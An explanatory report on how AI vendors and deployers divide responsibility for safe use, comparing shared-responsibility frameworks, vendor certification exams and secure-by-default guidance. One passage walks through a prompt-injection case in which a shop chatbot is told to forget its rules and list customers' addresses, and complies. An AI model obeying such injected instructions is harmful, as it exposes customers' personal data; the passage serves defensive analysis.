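# Vendor-run AI training and safety practice in the companies that deploy AI

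## How responsibility for safe AI use is divided between vendors and deployers

Vendors such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell AI models or platforms for building on them. They also run courses and exams on their products, publish design advice, and choose their products' default settings. Their customers are deployers, organisations that use the AI in their own work or in a service to the public. A hospital whose staff draft letters with an AI assistant is a deployer, and so is a shop with a chatbot on its website.

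When an AI system leaks data or misleads a customer, someone has to work out who was responsible for preventing it. Vendors address this with published lists of duties, which they adapted from cloud computing. The lists leave many duties to the deployer, including training its own staff, and the same vendors offer courses and advice to help deployers carry them out. Does this help make deployments safer, or does it mainly teach product skills and shift blame to the customer?

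### From model vendor to end user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations that build, supply, finance or use AI. Chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC are far upstream. Cloud companies rent out computing power, model developers use it to train models, other firms build applications on the models, and enterprises and consumers use the result. The paper treats the supply chain as a network because one company can be a cloud provider, a model developer and a seller of finished applications all at once. Cen and colleagues began their search from 36 large model developers, so the map is densest around those firms.

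Five of the roles matter most for safety practice. Suppose a shop wants a chatbot that answers questions about orders. A model vendor has trained the language model. A cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, offers it to developers alongside other vendors' models. A partner, meaning a consultancy or integrator enrolled in a vendor's programme, writes the chatbot and connects it to the shop's order database. The shop is the deployer, and the people who type into the chatbot are its end users. A shop with its own programmers might skip the partner, and one that buys a finished chatbot deals with a single supplier that has done most of the work of building it.

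European Union law divides the firms involved into model providers, system providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers better understand where and how people will use the product. A shop that deploys a model, for example, knows which of its records are sensitive, but only the vendor can inspect how the model was trained.

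Deployers never learn of some risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk comes from a combination of components and appears only in use. Public documentation gives deployers little help. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, systems that take actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing records, and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Nearly all the agents ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a few vendors could greatly improve or worsen what deployers know.

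A 2025 post for ISACA, a professional association in IT audit and governance, compares the model vendor to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the customer to a driver, who is responsible for speeding. The analogy is helpful but leaves out the driving test, which a public authority normally sets. In AI, the vendor often trains the users as well.

### Training, guidance and default settings

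A vendor can influence how deployers use its AI through training, guidance and default settings. Training consists of courses and exams that the vendor designs or controls, some of which lead to a certification. Guidance is written help, such as documentation, reference designs and published advice. For example, AWS (2026) publishes a security reference architecture for AI, which points readers to one matrix for sorting AI uses by their security needs and another for describing how much autonomy an agent has. Default settings are the values a product uses when the customer doesn't choose any.

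Vendor courses, guidance and product defaults depend on people to very different degrees. A course helps only if the right person attends, remembers it and has the authority to act on it. Guidance helps only if somebody looks it up, ideally before the launch. A default applies to every customer who doesn't change it, which protects them if the default is safe but exposes them all if it is careless.

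The three can also overlap in one product. AWS's *Prompt injection security*, a page of advice for Bedrock customers, explains that every Bedrock agent comes with a ready-made step that uses a model to judge whether a user's input is safe to process. The page recommends this step, but the customer has to enable it, so a developer who never reads the page may well launch without it.

### How the cloud industry divided the work

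The template for dividing responsibility between AI vendors and deployers is the shared responsibility model, in which a cloud provider publishes how it splits security duties with its customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware and software that run its services, and makes customers responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers what they put there.

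How responsibility is divided depends on the service. With Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual servers, the customer patches the operating system, maintains any software it installs and configures the firewall. With Amazon S3, which stores files, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer decides on encryption and who may open the files. If the customer sets the wrong permissions, which security specialists call a misconfiguration, strangers can read its data even though S3 is working as designed.

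The table below follows NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), advice from the US National Security Agency to cloud customers.

| Type of service | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (IaaS): rented servers, storage and networks | Physical equipment and the separation between customers | Operating system, applications, network rules |
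| Platform (PaaS): ready-made components for developers | Hardware, operating system, networking, platform software | Its own code, the service's configuration, network access between applications |
| Finished software (SaaS): email, file storage and the like | Hardware, operating system, networking, the application | The service's configuration |

Under all three arrangements, the customer is typically also responsible for its data, endpoints (such as laptops and phones), accounts and access rules. Microsoft says these four responsibilities always stay with the customer.

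The division is clear enough on paper, but the NSA warns that customers often assume the provider covers more than it does, and so fail to take steps they are responsible for. Cloud platforms carry out a customer's instructions without anyone at the provider reviewing them, and providers are not responsible for detecting attacks that exploit a customer's mistake. The NSA doesn't estimate how common the misunderstanding is. Its warning is about cloud computing, and AI deployers have had less time to learn their responsibilities than cloud customers, who have had years.

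AWS lists "awareness and training" among the controls it shares with customers, and explains that AWS trains its own employees while customers must train theirs. On the same page, AWS suggests that customers send their audit teams to its Cloud Audit Academy and hire partners with an AWS security credential, so it also offers help with the customer's share.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft extends the shared responsibility model to AI by dividing an AI product into three layers. The platform layer holds the AI model, the computing infrastructure that runs it, and a safety system that filters harmful instructions going in and harmful content coming out. The application layer is the program around the AI model, including the plugins and data connections that let the program reach other systems. This layer needs its own safety system to inspect what the application sends to the AI model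 and exchanges with the plugins. The usage layer covers what people do with the product and includes access controls, acceptable-use policies and user education.

Responsibility for the first two layers shifts between vendor and customer much as it does in the cloud. Microsoft runs both the platform and the application for Copilot, its finished AI assistant. On Azure AI, Microsoft's platform for developers, the customer designs the application and shares the work of tuning the model. A customer that brings its own model to rented servers is responsible for nearly everything above the infrastructure.

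Responsibility for the usage layer hardly shifts, even when customers buy finished software. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, these customers are still responsible for user training, usage policies and making sure that somebody reviews the AI's output. Microsoft describes user education as one of the customer's responsibilities under its Product Terms, the conditions on which it sells the service.

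Microsoft justifies the arrangement by arguing that users of generative AI shape the output far more than users of older software did, so their conduct matters more. The argument has some merit, since no vendor can check whether a hospital clerk reads a drafted letter before sending it. Microsoft also says users should learn about topics including privacy, ethics, and attacks that rely on convincing fake text, voices and video. It leaves the customer to decide how much training is enough and how to tell whether it worked.

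It also recommends that organisations start with finished products like Copilot and build their own only when those fall short, because this keeps the customer's share of the work small. This is probably good advice for a company with few security staff, but it also promotes Copilot.

### CoSAI's five layers

The cloud model has two parties, but an AI product can easily have four or five. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS Open, tried to account for this in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It divides the work among eight roles, including model provider, data provider, application developer, and end user. A partner that builds a chatbot for a client would count as an application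 developer.

The governing rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI distinguishes this party from those that are responsible and those that only "support". In the usual management sense, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For user training, the deploying organisation is accountable, the application developer is responsible, and model vendors, cloud platforms and makers of agent software only support. CoSAI and Microsoft both assign user training to someone other than the vendor, so a vendor that offers courses is helping with another party's duty.

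The rule of one accountable party is hard to keep for the most autonomous agents, where a deployer would presumably want it most. CoSAI grades agents by autonomy from level 0, where the AI only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across different domains and people review them afterwards. At the bottom of the scale, the user or the organisation is accountable for what the agent does. In the middle, the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, the agent's maker and the application developer share accountability, and CoSAI advises deployers of level 5 agents to put the maker's accountability in a contract.

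### A chatbot that gives away personal data

CoSAI tests its scheme on an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The attack gets past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. In the earlier shop example, this would happen if someone told the chatbot to forget its rules and list recent customers with their addresses, and it complied.

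CoSAI holds four parties responsible. The model provider is accountable for how easily the base model gives in to such messages, and should have documented the known weaknesses in its model card, the published description of a model's tests and limits. The cloud platform should have kept its customers' processes apart, so that the damage stayed within one of them. The application developer should have checked the input, added safeguards around the model, and set access controls that kept the chatbot away from personal data. The deployer should have classified its data by sensitivity, decided which of it the chatbot could see, and prepared a procedure for incidents.

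Of these duties, access controls mattered most in this case. A more resistant model would have lowered the odds of the attack working, and isolation on the cloud platform would have protected other companies' customers but not the shop's. Access controls would have made the attack nearly harmless, because an attacker gets very little from taking over a chatbot that can look up only the order of the person it is talking to. Those controls depend on the shop having said which data was off limits. If the shop built the chatbot itself, it was responsible for both identifying that data and setting the controls.

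In one table, CoSAI assigns responsibility for each kind of text that a model receives. Oddly, it makes the customer responsible for user input under every arrangement, from rented servers to finished software. That seems to make the shop responsible for what the attacker typed.

Vendors divide responsibility for prompt injection differently. AWS states in its Bedrock guidance that the responsibility for preventing it "lies with the customer", and compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody enters database commands into a web form. The database vendor secures the database, and the programmer has to stop the form from passing commands along. The comparison supports making customers responsible for access and input checks, but it is weaker on the model itself. AWS notes on the same page that newer models distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's text, and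 a customer cannot add that ability to an older model by writing better code. Microsoft builds filters into its platform, but its general cloud page lists "mitigating prompt injection risks" among the tasks customers remain accountable for. Developers would get different ideas of what to demand from a model vendor depending on whether they learned about prompt injection from AWS or CoSAI.

CoSAI hopes that clear layers of responsibility will stop firms from blaming each other. An upstream firm can change a model without the deployer's knowledge, and when harm follows, each can plausibly blame the other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes this as a "nobody's fault" environment. But CoSAI's framework sets no penalties and leaves consequences to regulation, contracts and company policy. In one dispute CoSAI cites, an airline's chatbot misstated the company's bereavement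 policy. A Canadian ruling made the airline, as the deployer, pay the customer $812.02, regardless of what the model vendor could have done better.

AI experts assign more responsibility to developers than the vendors' documents do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts, over three rounds, to rate who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies (governments, regulators, standards bodies) received median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for most risks. Users' ratings never exceeded "moderately responsible", although the experts judged users to be among the most vulnerable. One participant's reason was that developers decide critical parameters such as default settings. These ratings are opinions, and many of the risks are society-wide, such as cyberattacks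 and concentrated power, rather than problems like a shop's badly configured chatbot. Still, they suggest that responsibility could be divided differently from how vendors divide it, and some critics go further and call the vendors' division a way of shifting blame.

### What would count as real safety practice

Safety practice is what a deployer does to prevent harm: limiting what an agent can access, testing before launch, keeping logs, having people review the output, and responding to incidents. There are four levels of evidence for whether a vendor's efforts lead to any of these measures.

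1. People reached: how many took the course, read the guidance or hold the certificate.
2. Knowledge gained: whether they understand something about safe use that they did not understand before.
3. Behaviour changed: whether they build, configure or use AI systems more safely at work.
4. Harm reduced: whether fewer or smaller incidents happen than would have happened otherwise.

In the case of the shop's chatbot, training could succeed at one level and fail at the next. The chatbot's developers might all finish a security course without learning much. They might learn enough about database access to pass an exam, then leave the access wide open because the launch is on Friday or because another team controls the database. They might lock the database down properly and still suffer a leak through a plugin that the course never mentioned. If leaks did become rarer after the course, the cause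 might be a more resistant model that the vendor released that same month. Only a comparison with similar deployers who had no training could separate the effect of the course from that of the new model.

Unlike training, default settings can reduce harm without anybody learning anything. They should therefore be judged by whether deployers leave the safe setting on and whether incidents fall, rather than by the number of people reached or exam scores.

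Evidence also gets harder to find further down the list. A vendor knows how many people finished its course and what they scored, but what they did afterwards is visible mainly to their employers. Harm is the hardest to count because organisations don't report everything that goes wrong. The NSA, for example, thinks cloud breaches are probably more common than reports show. This difficulty makes it tempting to settle for first-level evidence such as training records, which show that somebody was reached. CoSAI lists these records among the main evidence that a deployer has met its duties in the business and usage layer.

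People hold four views on the value of vendors' safety efforts. Some trust vendor training, arguing that the company that built a product knows best how it fails and can reach the people who deploy it. Others rely on safe default settings, since these also protect deployers whose staff never took a course or forgot what it taught. A third group distrusts vendors as teachers because a company has little reason to dwell on the dangers of what it sells. A fourth would require outside standards, so that independent bodies or the law decide what safe practice is and check whether vendors and deployers follow it.

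## The case that vendor courses and certificates spread safe practice

The argument for vendor training starts from a shortage of skilled people. In *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, an August 2026 article in CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers, Anthropic's head of partnerships, Steve Corfield, predicts that companies will need millions of trained people to put AI to work. He thinks this workforce "barely exists today". In this argument, someone has to build the workforce and set the standard, and Anthropic intends to do both.

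One reason for vendors to do the teaching is that they know their products best. OpenAI (2026) says its research, product, safety and deployment teams all shape the courses in OpenAI Academy, its free training site. Anthropic's Applied AI team helps design the exams on Claude, its family of models. An outside teacher would struggle to match this knowledge because much of the relevant information isn't public, as Staufer and colleagues found when they examined AI agents.

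Vendors can also update a course when they change the product. OpenAI describes learning as "part of deployment" and says it can add new safety practices to the curriculum as its models develop. Anthropic's exam for developers suggests why this matters. Candidates should understand version pinning, according to the *CCDV-F Claude Certified Developer Foundations Study Guide* (2026) from Tutorials Dojo, a company that sells practice tests. Version pinning means keeping an application on one release of a model, because the next release may behave differently. A good general course on software security would explain access control just as well, but its author would probably learn about changes to Claude no sooner than Anthropic's customers.

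Anthropic has few staff relative to its number of customers, so it relies on partners to build systems for many of them. If it can get those partners to train their employees, safe habits could spread to customers it never deals with directly. Partners want Anthropic's recommendation, so it can press them to do this without waiting for a law.

These points have some force. But a company that knows its product's weak points may still choose to say little about them, and critics think vendors have commercial reasons to do so. The case therefore depends on what the courses contain, how strictly the exams test it and who gets to take them.

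### How Anthropic certifies people

Anthropic launched its first exam in March 2026 and expanded the programme in July. Its *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes one credential for everyday users of Claude, one for developers and two for architects, who design whole systems. The everyday credential, Associate, suits consultants and project leads as well as technical staff. The lower architect exam covers designing and building agent systems, and the higher one, Professional, adds governance and evaluation for large companies. Anthropic has since added a fifth credential, for experienced developers. The *Claude Certified Developer* page on Credly, which issues the digital badges, lists securing agents and leading incident response among the skills of those who earn it.

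The exams are fairly strict. Candidates have 120 minutes to answer multiple-choice questions, some with several correct answers and many built around a scenario. They sit the exam under supervision, online or at a test centre run by the assessment company Pearson, and must prove their identity. Anthropic sets the pass mark at 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000. It charges between $99 and $175, depending on the exam, before discounts. Candidates who fail must wait 14 days before trying again, 30 days after a second failure and 90 after a third, and can make at most four attempts in twelve months.

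Candidates can't use notes or an AI assistant. Excluding AI makes sense even though the job consists of working with it, because a consultant can produce a working chatbot with Claude's help without understanding how it might fail. In an Anthropic study from January 2026, described by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site, 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, against 67% for those who wrote the code themselves, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. A supervised exam might reveal this lack of understanding, which a record of course attendance almost certainly wouldn't.

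The checks are weaker at renewal. A certification lasts 12 months, after which the holder reviews what has changed and takes a free, unsupervised assessment. Anthropic originally set the period at six months. The longer period is easier on consultants, but it weakens the claim that vendor training keeps up with the product, because a holder may be working with several newer models by the time renewal is due. Without supervision, it's hard to know whether the holder has caught up, or even who answered the questions.

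### Why partners certify their staff

Certified staff help a firm rise through the tiers of Anthropic's partner network. For the top tier, Global Premier, Anthropic wants a firm to have 1,000 certified staff, 100 customers spread over three regions and 15 customers who publicly endorse it. The lower Select tier requires customer deployments from the past 12 months, active certified practitioners and at least one public customer story, according to *Making Sense joins Anthropic's Claude partner network* (Sugue, 2026), a report on a consultancy that had just reached that tier. Anthropic reviews each firm's standing every quarter and lists partners in a directory where potential clients can compare them.

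Partners in the Select tier and above also pay half price for exams. A firm that certifies more people can therefore gain a better listing and cheaper exams, and it has to keep those certifications current to hold its place. This incentive is probably the best part of the vendors' case, because a university or professional association can offer an excellent course on AI security but can't move a consultancy up the list that clients use to choose one.

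In *Claude Certified Architect*, a set of launch answers, Anthropic told partners that the exam would not affect their standing and would later open to the public. Within months certifications counted towards standing, but the exams remained closed to the public.

Firms have responded by promising to certify large numbers of people. Accenture has committed to 50,000 certified professionals and PwC to 30,000, as part of a total of 200,000 promised by ten large firms. Ascendion, a smaller engineering company, plans to certify all 8,000 of its engineers before 2027. Corfield told CRN that an event in Bengaluru meant to certify 5,000 people ended up with a waiting list of 29,000.

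The totals have grown quickly too. The latest come from Millward (2026), in *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*.

| Reported in 2026 | Certified people | Certifications issued | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 10,000 | not given | not given |
| July | more than 36,000 | not given | more than 1,300 |
| Late August | about 75,000 | about 85,000 | nearly 2,000 |
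| 2 October | not given | more than 175,000 | 46,000 |

The October figure counts certifications, and one person can hold several. In August each certified person held 1.13 on average. At that rate, 175,000 certifications would mean roughly 150,000 certified people, or fewer if consultants have earned more certifications each as Anthropic adds new ones. The jump from 2,000 companies to 46,000 in five weeks is also hard to believe. About 42,000 companies had registered with the partner network by August, so the October number looks more like a count of members than of firms with certified staff. Anthropic also waived exam fees for Global Premier partners until the end of August, which probably contributed to the summer's growth.

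By July 2026, more than 400,000 people had completed Claude training that year through Anthropic's free site for partners, about eleven times the number certified by then. These figures all show how many people the training reached. The exams also provide some evidence of knowledge, which is more than most corporate training programmes can offer, though Anthropic's totals don't show how much candidates knew before they started.

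The published tier requirements also don't cover what happens to clients after launch. CRN reports that Anthropic considers the quality of deployments, but the three Global Premier thresholds are for numbers of certified staff, customers and endorsements. A client whose data had leaked would presumably refuse to endorse the firm responsible, so endorsements offer some check on safety. The check is weak, because a partner with 100 clients needs only 15 of them to endorse it.

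### How AWS and OpenAI compare

AWS runs a more conventional exam programme. Its AI Practitioner exam is for people who use AI on AWS but don't necessarily build it, including staff in business roles. The exam costs $100, and the certification lasts three years. Holders can renew it by passing the latest version of the exam or by earning a more advanced machine learning certification. Anthropic requires a lighter check every year. The field changes so fast that holders' knowledge can go out of date between renewals under either arrangement.

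AWS's professional-level Generative AI Developer exam is considerably harder. AWS aims it at people with at least two years' experience building production applications and a year of hands-on work with generative AI. The pass mark is 750 on a scale from 100 to 1,000, compared with 700 for the practitioner exam. Because these marks come from different exams, they can't be used to judge whether AWS or Anthropic examines more strictly.

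OpenAI Academy is designed for a much wider audience. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can take its 14 courses, which last between 30 minutes and three hours. To earn a badge, a learner must finish a course and score at least 80% on 10 to 20 questions drawn at random from a bank of 50. A learner who fails can try again with a new selection. OpenAI says these badges are not certifications, and it runs a separate certification scheme.

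A badge from OpenAI Academy is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass in an AWS or Anthropic exam, but it reaches people those exams barely reach. A hospital clerk who drafts letters with an AI assistant will never sit an architect's exam, but might well spend an hour on *AI Foundations*, which covers reviewing the AI's output and using it responsibly.

### How much of the teaching is about safety

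According to AWS, 20% of the scored content in its professional exam covers "AI Safety, Security, and Governance". In its practitioner exam, 14% covers responsible AI and another 14% covers security, compliance and governance.

The practitioner exam has the larger share, but it is less demanding. AWS expects candidates to identify features of responsible AI, understand prompt injection as a security concern and describe how an organisation governs its data. Implementing security protocols and developing governance policies are outside the exam's scope. A manager with this certificate should be able to ask a sensible question about who can see the shop's order database, while the professional exam is for the developer who has to restrict access to it.

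Test-preparation companies have published similar breakdowns of Anthropic's exams. Security and safety make up 8.1% of the developer exam, according to Tutorials Dojo. That part covers prompt injection, data leaks, the protection of passwords and keys, and least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. It also covers hooks, code that runs automatically at a set point and can block a destructive action such as deleting files. These subjects are well chosen, but choosing and optimising models makes up more than twice as much of the exam, at 16.8%. Evaluation, testing and debugging together make up only 2.6%, which seems very little for people who will decide whether a chatbot is ready to launch.

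The professional architect exam gives more weight to safe practice. Tutorials Dojo's *CCAR-P Claude Certified Architect Professional Study Guide* (2026) lists governance, safety and risk management at 14% of the exam and evaluation, testing and optimisation at 16%.

The lower architect exam is harder to judge. CloudThat's *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Exam Guide* lists five subjects: agent architecture (27%), configuring Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code (20%), prompt engineering (20%), tool design (18%) and context management (15%). None has safety in its name. Whizlabs, another test-preparation company, says all five involve governance, safety and reliability, and gives examples such as designing systems that "fail safely rather than silently".

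Both descriptions could be right. A question about tool design might cover whether a customer-service agent should be able to issue refunds without approval, which is also a safety question. The same could apply to the AWS exams. Conversely, a question in a security section may test only whether the candidate can name the right product. The percentages are a rough guide to emphasis, and a reader would need to see the questions to know how much each exam tests safe practice.

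| Credential | Intended for | Assessment | Share named for safety, security or governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Developer Foundations | Engineers at partner firms | Supervised exam, pass mark 720 | 8.1% |
| Anthropic, Architect Foundations | Architects at partner firms | Supervised exam, pass mark 720 | No separate subject |
| Anthropic, Architect Professional | Senior architects at partner firms | Supervised exam, pass mark 720 | 14% |
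| AWS, AI Practitioner | Anyone using AI on AWS | Supervised exam, pass mark 700 | 28% |
| AWS, Generative AI Developer | Experienced developers | Exam, pass mark 750 | 20% |
| OpenAI Academy badge | Anyone with a ChatGPT account | 10 to 20 questions, pass mark 80% | No separate course |

The courses support the vendors' case better than the percentages do. Anthropic's preparation course for the professional *Claude Certified Architect* exam teaches candidates to screen a model's inputs and outputs and to check permission before the model uses a tool. Candidates also learn to make the system fail closed, so that it refuses a request if a check breaks, and to decide which outputs a person should review, considering the system's confidence and whether a mistake could be reversed.

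An architect who applied this to the shop's chatbot would put a permission check between the model and the order database, the kind of control that mattered most in CoSAI's example of a leaking chatbot. Vendor training therefore covers more than product skills. At its most advanced level, Anthropic's programme teaches much of what a careful deployer would want its partner to know.

Product knowledge and safety also overlap. One of Tutorials Dojo's practice questions asks how a company can enforce security settings on Claude Code across several teams of engineers. The right answer is to use centrally managed settings, which developers cannot override. One wrong answer is to publish recommended settings and ask each team to apply them. An engineer who had only studied general security principles might know that central control is better without knowing that Claude Code offers it.

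### What a pass shows about safety knowledge

Even an exam with plenty of safety content can certify somebody who did badly on that part. About 13 of the 65 scored questions on AWS's professional exam (20%) deal with safety, security and governance. But AWS uses what it calls compensatory scoring, so candidates have to pass the exam as a whole but not each section.

If AWS converted correct answers to its scale in a straight line, a candidate would need roughly 47 correct answers out of 65 to reach the passing score of 750. A candidate who got 41 of the 52 non-safety questions right would then need only 6 of the 13 safety questions, a failing mark for that section by any ordinary standard. A candidate with 47 correct answers elsewhere could get every safety question wrong and still receive the certificate.

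The real threshold may be different. AWS scales scores to adjust for small differences in difficulty between versions of the exam, so 750 doesn't mean 75% of questions correct, and its exam guide doesn't give the number of correct answers needed to pass. The extreme case is also very unlikely. Guessing would get about three of the 13 questions right if each had four options and one correct answer, and anyone who had mastered the rest of the exam would probably have learned something about security.

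We therefore can't estimate from this calculation how many certified developers are weak on safety, and there may be few. But a deployer who hires a certified developer knows only that this person did well enough across the whole exam, not how they did on the 13 questions that matter most for preventing a leak.

AWS could require a minimum score in each section, but one or two lucky guesses would noticeably change a result based on 13 questions. AWS advises caution in reading section results. A fair minimum would probably need a longer safety section or a separate safety exam.

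Anthropic's rules also set one pass mark for the whole exam and list no minimum for any section. Security and safety make up 8.1% of the exam, which would be about five questions if it were as long as AWS's. Candidates get a report showing the percentage they answered correctly in each section, so a cautious deployer could ask a partner's staff to show theirs. The partner may not have these scores, because Anthropic's partner portal shows only how many certifications the firm holds.

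### Who can take the exams

The most obvious gap in Anthropic's programme is that deployers' own staff can't get certified. Its summer 2026 exam rules require an email address from a recognised partner company and explicitly exclude customers. If a shop hires a partner to build its chatbot, the partner's developers can take the exam, but not the shop employee who decides which records the chatbot may see or the colleague who has to respond when something goes wrong.

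Anthropic reserves its most reliable test of knowledge for a group that often leaves once the system is running. This fits poorly with Microsoft's and CoSAI's divisions of responsibility, which both make the deployer responsible for user training.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the partner's staff are the right people to test because they make many of the technical decisions. In *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption* (Millward, 2026), Corfield describes partners helping customers with everything from deployment to measuring results. One well-trained architect might design systems for a dozen clients, so certifying the architect could do more good than certifying one employee at each client. The professional course also teaches architects to prepare a handover that still works after they leave, and to help the client's team run the system.

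This is a reasonable answer for companies that hire certified partners. It doesn't help a company whose own programmers connect Claude to its database over a weekend, and that company may need the training more. It also doesn't cover a plugin that someone adds a year after the handover and the architect never saw.

Free courses fill part of the gap. Anthropic opened Claude Academy, its online learning site, in September 2026, and by early October it had 27 courses and about 8 million visitors. Wallstreetcn reports that Claude Academy's public courses are free and open to everyone. OpenAI Academy is also free, and companies can get reports on which employees took part and finished. But the courses that reach the most people also test them the least. A visitor may leave after a minute, and completion reports only measure how many people a course reached.

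Anthropic has also begun to train some customers more intensively. In *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), the company commits $100 million to training 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, or about $10,000 each. The first groups include engineers from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Morgan Stanley and Novo Nordisk, and consultants from Accenture and Deloitte. Participants spend three days building systems for a simulated company, take a practical test on the fourth, and then work for 12 weeks on a real project at their own organisation with support from Anthropic's engineers. The work includes taking a system through a security review. Those who pass a final assessment earn the full badge, and Anthropic expects to award the first in early 2027.

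This comes much closer to testing safety practice than any multiple-choice exam, because engineers have to build something and defend it to the people who check its security. It is also far smaller. Organisations must nominate experienced software engineers and name the Claude project each will lead, so a hospital or shop without such engineers would have nobody to send.

Steve Corfield of Anthropic seems to recognise the limits of large trainee numbers. In *Anthropic's Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers* (Millward, 2026), he worries about other companies' announcements of millions of trainees and asks, "what are you actually doing?" He says Anthropic is making its exams hard on purpose, and calls preparing both partners and customers a "duty of care". That goes further than CoSAI's framework, which asks model vendors only to support user training. Geoffroy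 Pajot, who manages AI partnerships at the consultancy Capgemini, adds that clients want to know that a consultant can solve real problems and aren't talking about certification counts.

Anthropic now presents its academy as being for customers as well as partners, and it may well open its partner-only exams to customers too. AWS already offers its practitioner exam to anyone, so a vendor can run certification without limiting it to partners. Opening the exams would let a deployer test the people who keep working with a system after the partner leaves. Those people would still have to want the certificate, though, and a shop or a hospital can't use it to move up a partner tier.

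## The case for safe default settings over training

People who favour safe defaults over training argue that most customers never change a setting, so the vendor should pick the safe one before selling the product. A vendor can also correct a bad default once for everybody, whereas a course has to reach each developer who might make the same mistake.

The number of settings also counts against training. According to Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025), the company had increased the security defaults in Azure Local, a version of its cloud that runs on customers' own hardware, by 25%. There are hundreds of these settings. No administrator will learn them all from a course or keep up with the additions.

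### CISA's guidance to software makers

The fullest statement of this view is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. They published it in April 2023 and expanded it that October. It applies to makers of AI systems and models as well as makers of ordinary software.

CISA calls a product secure by default if it resists the most common attacks as delivered, with no extra charge or work for the customer. It compares these protections to seat belts, which come with every new car. Customers can still change the settings, but the product should warn them of the risk.

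CISA is especially critical of hardening guides, which tell customers how to make a product safer after they buy it. Many customers don't know these guides exist, and those who find one may lack the expertise to follow it. Attackers can also read the guides to learn which features are weak. CISA wants vendors to build the advice into the product and instead publish "loosening guides", which explain the risks of switching a protection off. Under this approach, AWS would turn on its input check for Bedrock agents by default, which customers currently have to do themselves, and its documentation would tell developers the risks of disabling it.

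Vendor training has some of the same weaknesses as a hardening guide, since it also has to reach the right person.

### Who is to blame for a bad setting

The shared responsibility model makes it easy for vendors to blame a breach on the customer's settings. CISA has seen vendors say a breach happened because the customer hadn't enabled a security feature or followed the hardening guide. CISA thinks vendors should instead work out whether the feature would have prevented the breach and, if so, consider turning it on by default at no extra charge. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, compared software to the cars of the mid-20th century, when people blamed driver error for deaths that better design could have prevented.

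This criticism is most convincing when the vendor chose a risky default setting for convenience. CISA says vendors often switch features on so that customers can use them straight away, which also gives attackers more ways in. In that case, the customer has only kept a setting the vendor chose. The vendor is harder to blame when a developer reads a clear warning and switches off the protection anyway.

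Vendors reply that only customers know their own data and needs. Google Cloud tells customers that they are the experts on their security and regulatory requirements, and on what their confidential data needs. The vendors are right, because they can't always tell whether a file is an image that a museum wants strangers to download or a record that a hospital never does.

But this is a reason to let customers change the setting, not to start with the risky one. If the vendor doesn't know whether a file is confidential, it can keep the file private until the customer decides otherwise. The museum then loses a few minutes, while the opposite default could expose the hospital's patients. CISA agrees that customers' senior executives should decide how to trade security against other needs. The disagreement is about what should happen when nobody at the customer has decided.

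### Google's "shared fate"

Google Cloud accepts part of the criticism. It says shared responsibility "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes", because every service has its own options and customers struggle to find the best configuration. It proposes "shared fate", in which the provider works more closely with customers on the security responsibilities that fall to them.

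Google offers blueprints, ready-made code for setting up a system with many of Google's security recommendations already switched on. It also publishes guides to the main early decisions, such as how to organise accounts and networks. Customers can share data about their security with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz and ask for an insurance quote.

Blueprints improve on a page of advice because the customer gets the safe settings along with the working system. But they only protect customers who choose to use them, so they are somewhere between guidance and a default. The division of duties also stays much the same, with customers always responsible for their data and access policies. The term "shared fate" overstates how much risk the vendor shares, since insurers would presumably cover the loss from a customer's breach, and only if the customer had bought a policy.

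### Where the pledge stands in 2026

CISA can't require vendors to follow its guidance, so in May 2024 it asked them to sign its *Secure by Design Pledge*. The pledge has seven goals, including wider use of MFA, fewer default passwords, easier security updates and better logs for detecting intrusions. Signers promise a good-faith effort over the following year. CISA suggests turning MFA on by default as one way to increase its use, but each company decides how to pursue that goal. CISA doesn't enforce the pledge or verify that signers keep it.

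CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives objected, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. The softer pledge began with 68 signers and had 367 by July 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a post by the security consultancy Bright Defense. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, an earlier list of 267 companies, includes AWS and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI, though either may have joined since.

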